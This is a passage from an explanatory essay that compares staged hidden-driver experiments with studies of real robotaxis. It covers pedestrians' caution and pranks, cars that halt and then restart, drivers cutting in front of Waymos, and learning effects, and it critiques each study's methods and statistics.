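For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 people in American cities where driverless cars operated. A recruitment agency found 43 of them, seven came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars, and those seven referred the other two. Many knew the cars well, and 26 encountered them on foot at least once a week. The table shows how many people mentioned each response.

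| Response to automated vehicles | People who mentioned it (of 52) |
|---|---|
| Being more cautious, hesitant or defensive | 19 |
| Waiting for the car to pass | 17 |
| Responding to the car's movements | 17 |
| Waving or staring at the car | 16 |
| Slowing down to leave more distance | 15 |
| Criticising, avoiding, protesting against or attacking the cars | 14 |
| Cutting the car off, slowing it down or stepping in front of it | 10 |
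| Trying to make eye contact with the car | 9 |

These answers seem to contradict the Stanford result, in which nearly everyone walked in front of the car. One interviewee said they probably wouldn't cross in front of an automated vehicle and would "wait for it to go". But others no longer saw much difference between automated vehicles and other cars. Twenty-three described the automated cars' driving as natural or human-like, and one said, "I don't even think about it, another car on the road."

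The counts don't show how often people behave in these ways. Someone who waited for a robotaxi once counts the same as someone who always waits, and others may always wait but not have mentioned it. The interviewees spoke as drivers and cyclists as well as pedestrians, and some described cars with a safety operator on board. The researchers asked them to compare encounters with automated and ordinary cars, which probably prompted them to think of differences.

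The settings differed too. Pedestrians at Stanford had the right of way over a car leaving a car park, while one interviewee had stopped for a driverless car because it was dark. The same person might reasonably cross in the first situation and wait in the second. The interviews are good evidence that some people remain cautious after many encounters, but we can't infer from them whether most people cross differently.

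Observing how people behave would be a better test. Hulse's *Pedestrians' perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* combined a survey of 267 people with observations of pedestrians around automated shuttle pods in London. Nordhoff and colleagues cite it among studies with mixed results, in which some pedestrians accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles and others waited for them to stop. In another trial, described in a report published by TRL, a British transport research organisation, observers recorded how people behaved around automated vehicles in a shared space and collected baseline observations there. These trials test the hidden-driver studies only indirectly, because a shuttle pod doesn't look like an ordinary car with nobody at the wheel.

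### Twenty minutes among robotaxis in Guangzhou

Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, took 33 people to a zebra crossing without traffic lights in an area where commercial robotaxis operate. All of them lived nearby, and 31 were under 35. They had 20 minutes to cross the 15-metre road as many times as they safely could.

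Robotaxis passed at random, so the company Pony.ai sent another automated car to drive through the junction repeatedly. A safety driver sat in the front but never intervened. The researchers told participants that the car was "fully unmanned", so the experiment involved some staging even though the driving was automated.

Chang and colleagues report that trust in automated vehicles rose, but they don't give the average scores before and after. The effect of time alone wasn't significant in their statistical model (p = 0.2). This doesn't rule out a rise, because the figure applies to a person who scores zero on a scale of how people feel about interacting with automated vehicles, including how safe they feel crossing in front of one. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so no participant could score zero.

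The evidence for a rise comes from how this score related to trust. Each extra point went with 0.69 points more trust before the crossings and 0.82 points more afterwards, a significant change (p = 0.01). People who were comfortable with the cars seem to have gained the most trust. But participants answered the questions for this score only after the 20 minutes, so a good experience could have raised both the score and their later trust. The experiment also had no comparison group that crossed among ordinary cars, and 20 uneventful minutes at any crossing might make people more confident.

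People who reported making more mistakes as pedestrians, such as crossing without looking, also trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people made mistakes during the experiment and saw the cars respond safely. However, the model links mistakes to trust in general, not to the change in trust, so it doesn't support this explanation over others, such as the possibility that careless people worry less about cars.

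A drone hovering at 50 metres filmed every crossing, but the paper doesn't analyse what people did. Ordinary cars used the same road, so the researchers could use the footage to compare the gaps each person accepted in front of robotaxis and other vehicles. Hidden-driver studies try to estimate this difference. The change in trust is no substitute for measuring it, as the ratings in Alcalá showed.

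### Cars that stop and then start again

Like the hidden driver at Stanford, real automated cars sometimes stop and then start again just as people begin to cross. For *The Halting Problem*, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos (University of Copenhagen, 2023). In one clip, a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street, and the two adults waved an approaching automated car on (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*). The car stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then started moving just as they began to cross. They jumped back onto the pavement, and a passenger shouted an apology from the back seat.

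This is probably the staged studies' most impressive success, because the Stanford team anticipated both the fault and the confusion it would cause. But they did not anticipate how the problem could begin. The family had gestured for the car to go first, and most human drivers would have gone. Researchers had worried mainly that pedestrians would no longer see a driver's gestures, but here the car failed to act on the pedestrians' gestures. A staged study could easily miss this, because a hidden driver who sees somebody wave will find it hard not to respond.

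Brown (2024) warns in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that the same halting could spread worldwide unless researchers solve it before companies deploy the cars more widely. Brown and colleagues note that researchers have since identified the problem in robots. People are more likely to upload a video when something goes wrong, so the clips can't show how often the problem happens.

Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews suggest that many residents have seen something similar. Of the 52 interviewees, 27 mentioned cars getting stuck, and seven mentioned cars that stopped abruptly and soon moved off again. Interviewees who called the cars unpredictable were also more likely to mention caution, distrust and stress.

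These associations fit the prediction that odd movement causes confusion, but they are weak evidence for it. Talkative people mention more of everything, which makes unrelated themes appear to go together. The study also had more than 50 themes. Even 50 themes make 1,225 possible pairs, and about 60 of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Unless the researchers corrected for this, some of the associations are probably accidental.

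### Testing and abusing the cars

Some of the interviewees described pranks much like the ones in Mexico City. One had ridden more and more slowly in a bicycle lane until the driverless car behind stopped completely. Another liked to step off the kerb at the last second, and said, "It has gotten really fun to play with them."

The staged studies therefore correctly predicted that some people would test the cars. The number of people who attack them is harder to estimate. Fourteen interviewees mentioned resistance, but this category includes criticising the cars on social media and taking another route to avoid them. People may also hesitate to tell an interviewer that they have damaged a car. Nordhoff and colleagues cite studies of people who take advantage of automated vehicles, sabotage them or bully them, including *Resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2024).

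The interviews also partly answer the earlier objection that the staged cars' fake sensors might have provoked people, because real robotaxis are conspicuous too. Fifty interviewees said they recognised them by their sensors, and only 34 mentioned the missing driver. A staged car without roof sensors would have been less realistic, although large "driverless" stickers may still have encouraged people to test the car.

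The motives may differ, however. Someone who steps in front of a staged car for the first time is finding out whether it will stop, whereas the interviewee who enjoyed stepping off the kerb already expected it to. A single staged encounter can show that curiosity, but not how people behave once they expect the car to stop.

### Why it might pay to exploit a cautious car

In *Pedestrians, autonomous vehicles, and cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to predict that people would exploit automated cars. The argument, as summarised in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), is that if a car always yields, other road users do best by always going first.

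A simple version shows why certainty matters so much. Let B be what a pedestrian gains by crossing now instead of waiting, C the cost of being hit, and q the probability that the car will hit them. Crossing is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × B > q × C, or equivalently q < B / (B + C)

If being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting a few seconds, a pedestrian should cross only when the risk of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. An ordinary driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car never hits anybody, the risk is zero, and crossing is worthwhile even to save half a second.

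Pedestrians respond to the risk they think they face. Nordhoff and colleagues found that people who trusted automated vehicles were more likely to mention taking advantage of them, which fits this argument. But people also wait out of politeness or habit, which the formula leaves out.

Real robotaxis don't always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes an experiment by Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler. Fowler would step onto a marked crosswalk in San Francisco, look at the approaching Waymo and wait to see whether it would stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that didn't. He doesn't seem to have counted the ones that did, so we can't calculate a failure rate or compare it with that of human drivers.

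Waymo told Fowler that its software is designed to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If so, a car might stop for a person who strides out but not for one who pauses to see what the car will do, because pausing might look like a decision not to cross. Pedestrians would then benefit from the boldness that Millard-Ball predicted. The Wall Street Journal reports that Waymo has also made its cars more assertive, so what people learned about them a few years ago may no longer be true.

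### A staged test with drivers

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022), the best-known field experiment on exploitation, used a staged car. Eighteen men drove their own cars along a quiet 3-kilometre road in the Netherlands, where they met a Toyota Prius that looked ordinary on some runs and had a fake laser scanner and a "Self-driving" sticker on others. The same professional driver sat visibly at the wheel on every run. When the car was supposed to be automated, he held the bottom of the wheel so that his hands were harder to see.

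At the start of each run, participants waited in a parking area with one hand raised while the Prius approached at 40 km/h. They lowered the hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. Participants accepted significantly shorter critical gaps in front of the supposedly automated car, although they didn't report trusting it more than the ordinary one. The researchers had shown them pictures of both versions and explained how to tell them apart, so the participants probably guessed that the study was about the difference.

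Before the last three automated runs, nine participants read a note saying that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do, and eight read one saying that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. The average critical gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds in the reassured group and from 6.72 to 6.54 seconds in the warned group. Only the reassured group's change right after reading the note was significant.

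Reassurance may have made drivers bolder, but the reassured group had started with gaps about two seconds longer, so it could shorten them more. Everyone also had more practice by then. Some participants said the warning hadn't worried them because a person was on board to take over, but an empty robotaxi would have no such person.

Participants also pulled in closer after overtaking once they had read the reassuring note, leaving 1.3 seconds instead of 1.7. When they drove behind the Prius, they kept about the same distance whether or not it looked automated. Soni and colleagues explain that drivers take advantage of an automated car when it is behind them and has to keep the distance, but not when they have to keep it themselves. This is plausible, but the satellite positioning used to measure following distance was accurate only to 4 metres, or about a quarter of a second at 60 km/h, so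 the study could have missed a small difference.

Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, correctly describe this as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. Alhuraish and colleagues cite it as a field experiment that confirmed exploitation, without mentioning that a person drove the car. They also say that it found shorter following distances, which it didn't. When staged results are cited this way in research on real automated vehicles, readers can mistake a prediction for evidence that it came true.

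### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for the same behaviour around real automated cars. Waymo publishes short recordings of its cars and the traffic around them. The researchers searched 25,906 of these for drivers who changed lanes and cut in front of either the Waymo or another vehicle nearby.

| Measure | In front of the Waymo | In front of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
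| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |
| Median of the smallest distance during the lane change | 12.10 m | 13.21 m |

Drivers left a gap about 2 metres shorter in front of the Waymo, the direction Soni and colleagues' experiment predicted. But very short gaps were rarer in front of the Waymo, which is hard to explain if drivers were exploiting it recklessly. These results don't show that pedestrians also take shorter gaps.

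Traffic around the Waymo was also faster, so more of its cut-ins may have happened on larger roads. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. Speed therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but road type and traffic density still might.

Spacing is harder to deal with. Waymo's cars leave more room in front of them than human drivers do, as the researchers acknowledge, so other drivers have more chances to cut in. The data contain only the gaps that drivers accepted, so they don't separate drivers' willingness to cut in from their opportunities to do so. To estimate a critical gap, researchers would also need the gaps that drivers rejected.

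Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference as a sign that people approach the Waymo faster because they expect it to give way. It could just as well mean that drivers needed less room because they were pulling ahead, since a faster car that has entered the lane moves away from the car behind it. If the medians describe typical cars, the gap in front of the Waymo grows by 1.9 metres per second and the gap in front of another vehicle by 1.1. At constant speeds, the two gaps would be equal after 2.3 seconds.

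Two of the reported numbers also conflict under the paper's definitions. The minimum distance is the smallest separation during the whole lane change, including the moment of entry, so it can't be larger than the gap on entry. Yet the median minimum distance for the Waymo is 12.10 metres, compared with an entry gap of 7.58 metres. At least one of the two measures must differ from its description. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, the 2-metre difference is only tentative support for the prediction.

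Other analyses of such recordings have similar problems. Rahmani and colleagues review several in which drivers followed automated vehicles more closely than ordinary ones, a difference the staged Dutch experiment didn't find. They also cite critics who attribute such results to biases in data that the automated vehicles collect themselves, or to differences in how those vehicles drive. In their own analysis of junctions with stop signs, Waymo's and Lyft's vehicles behaved differently, so a result for one company's vehicles may not apply to another's.

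Comparable recordings exist for pedestrians and cyclists. *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?* extracts their encounters with automated vehicles from 1,492 hours of recorded trips in the United States. Such data could check the pedestrian studies more directly than lane changes do, provided researchers also measure how people behave around ordinary cars on the same streets.

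### Novelty and learning

People who encountered a staged car in 2015 had probably never seen a real driverless one. A survey of 8,567 Americans by the TBD National Center found that 81% now know that companies offer rides in automated vehicles, though only 7% have taken one. The idea of a driverless car is no longer surprising, but encountering one still may be, especially outside the few cities where robotaxis operate.

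Twenty-four of Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees talked about being familiar with the cars. One had found them "a little unsettling" at first and was getting used to them. Such memories suggest that the early reaction was partly a novelty effect, but the researchers interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't measure the change. Some of the novelty seems to wear off quickly, since cyclists in Delft slowed down more on their first pass of the staged car than on the next three.

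Getting used to a car isn't the same as learning how it behaves. As the strangeness fades, people should go back to treating the car like any other. But if they also learn that it reliably stops, they may begin to take shorter gaps than they would in front of an ordinary car. An invented example shows how the two could combine. After n earlier encounters, let the difference between a person's critical gap for a driverless car and for an ordinary one be

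difference in seconds = 0.6 × e^(−n/5) − 0.4 × (1 − e^(−n/20))

The first term is the novelty effect, which fades quickly, and the second is the slower effect of learning. At the first encounter, the person leaves a gap 0.6 seconds longer than for an ordinary car. The two effects cancel out after about eight encounters, and after 50 the person accepts a gap almost 0.4 seconds shorter than for an ordinary car. Street studies would therefore correctly find that driverless cars make newcomers more cautious and residents bolder.

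Soni and colleagues found tentative evidence of learning. Among drivers who slowed down behind the supposedly automated car before overtaking it, the gap they left when pulling back in shrank over successive encounters (a correlation of −0.51). Drivers who overtook without slowing showed no such trend. The researchers don't report the same correlation for the ordinary car, so the drivers whose gaps shrank may only have been getting used to the road. The reassuring notes came late in the session and could also have contributed.

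What pedestrians learn depends on how the cars behave. One person interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues no longer worried because the cars had stopped "time and time again". Someone who had Fowler's week at the crosswalk would learn not to rely on the cars stopping. Researchers could measure this learning by filming how new residents, or people in a city about to get robotaxis, cross in the first week, after a month and after a year. They would need to film the same people around ordinary cars too, since crossing habits also change with the seasons and the traffic.

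### Exchanging a staged car for a real one

None of the robotaxi studies discussed here alternated a real driverless car with a staged copy at the same site. The Alcalá experiment had a real automated car but no wizard. Stanford in 2015 differs from San Francisco or Guangzhou a decade later in the place, the people, the car and how it drove, so any of these could explain a mismatch.

The comparison of software with a hidden driver suggested for a test track would also work at a busy crossing in a robotaxi zone. Researchers would need to add an identical car with a visible driver, because hidden-driver studies are meant to predict how much people's behaviour changes when they can't see a driver. If people wait half a second longer for the staged car than for the car with a visible driver, they should also wait about half a second longer for the real driverless car.

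The study would have to be large. If 90% of pedestrians crossed in front of each car, staged or real, researchers would need about 620 pedestrians per car to have an 80% chance of showing that the two percentages differ by no more than 5 points. They would need more if many pedestrians walked in groups. The Nottingham team filmed 520 people in total, so a study of this size is ambitious but feasible at a busy crossing.

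Pedestrians in such a place would already be familiar with robotaxis and would probably mistake the staged car for one. The experiment could therefore test whether a hidden driver is a good substitute for software today, but testing whether the early studies correctly measured how people react to their first driverless car would require a city without robotaxis.
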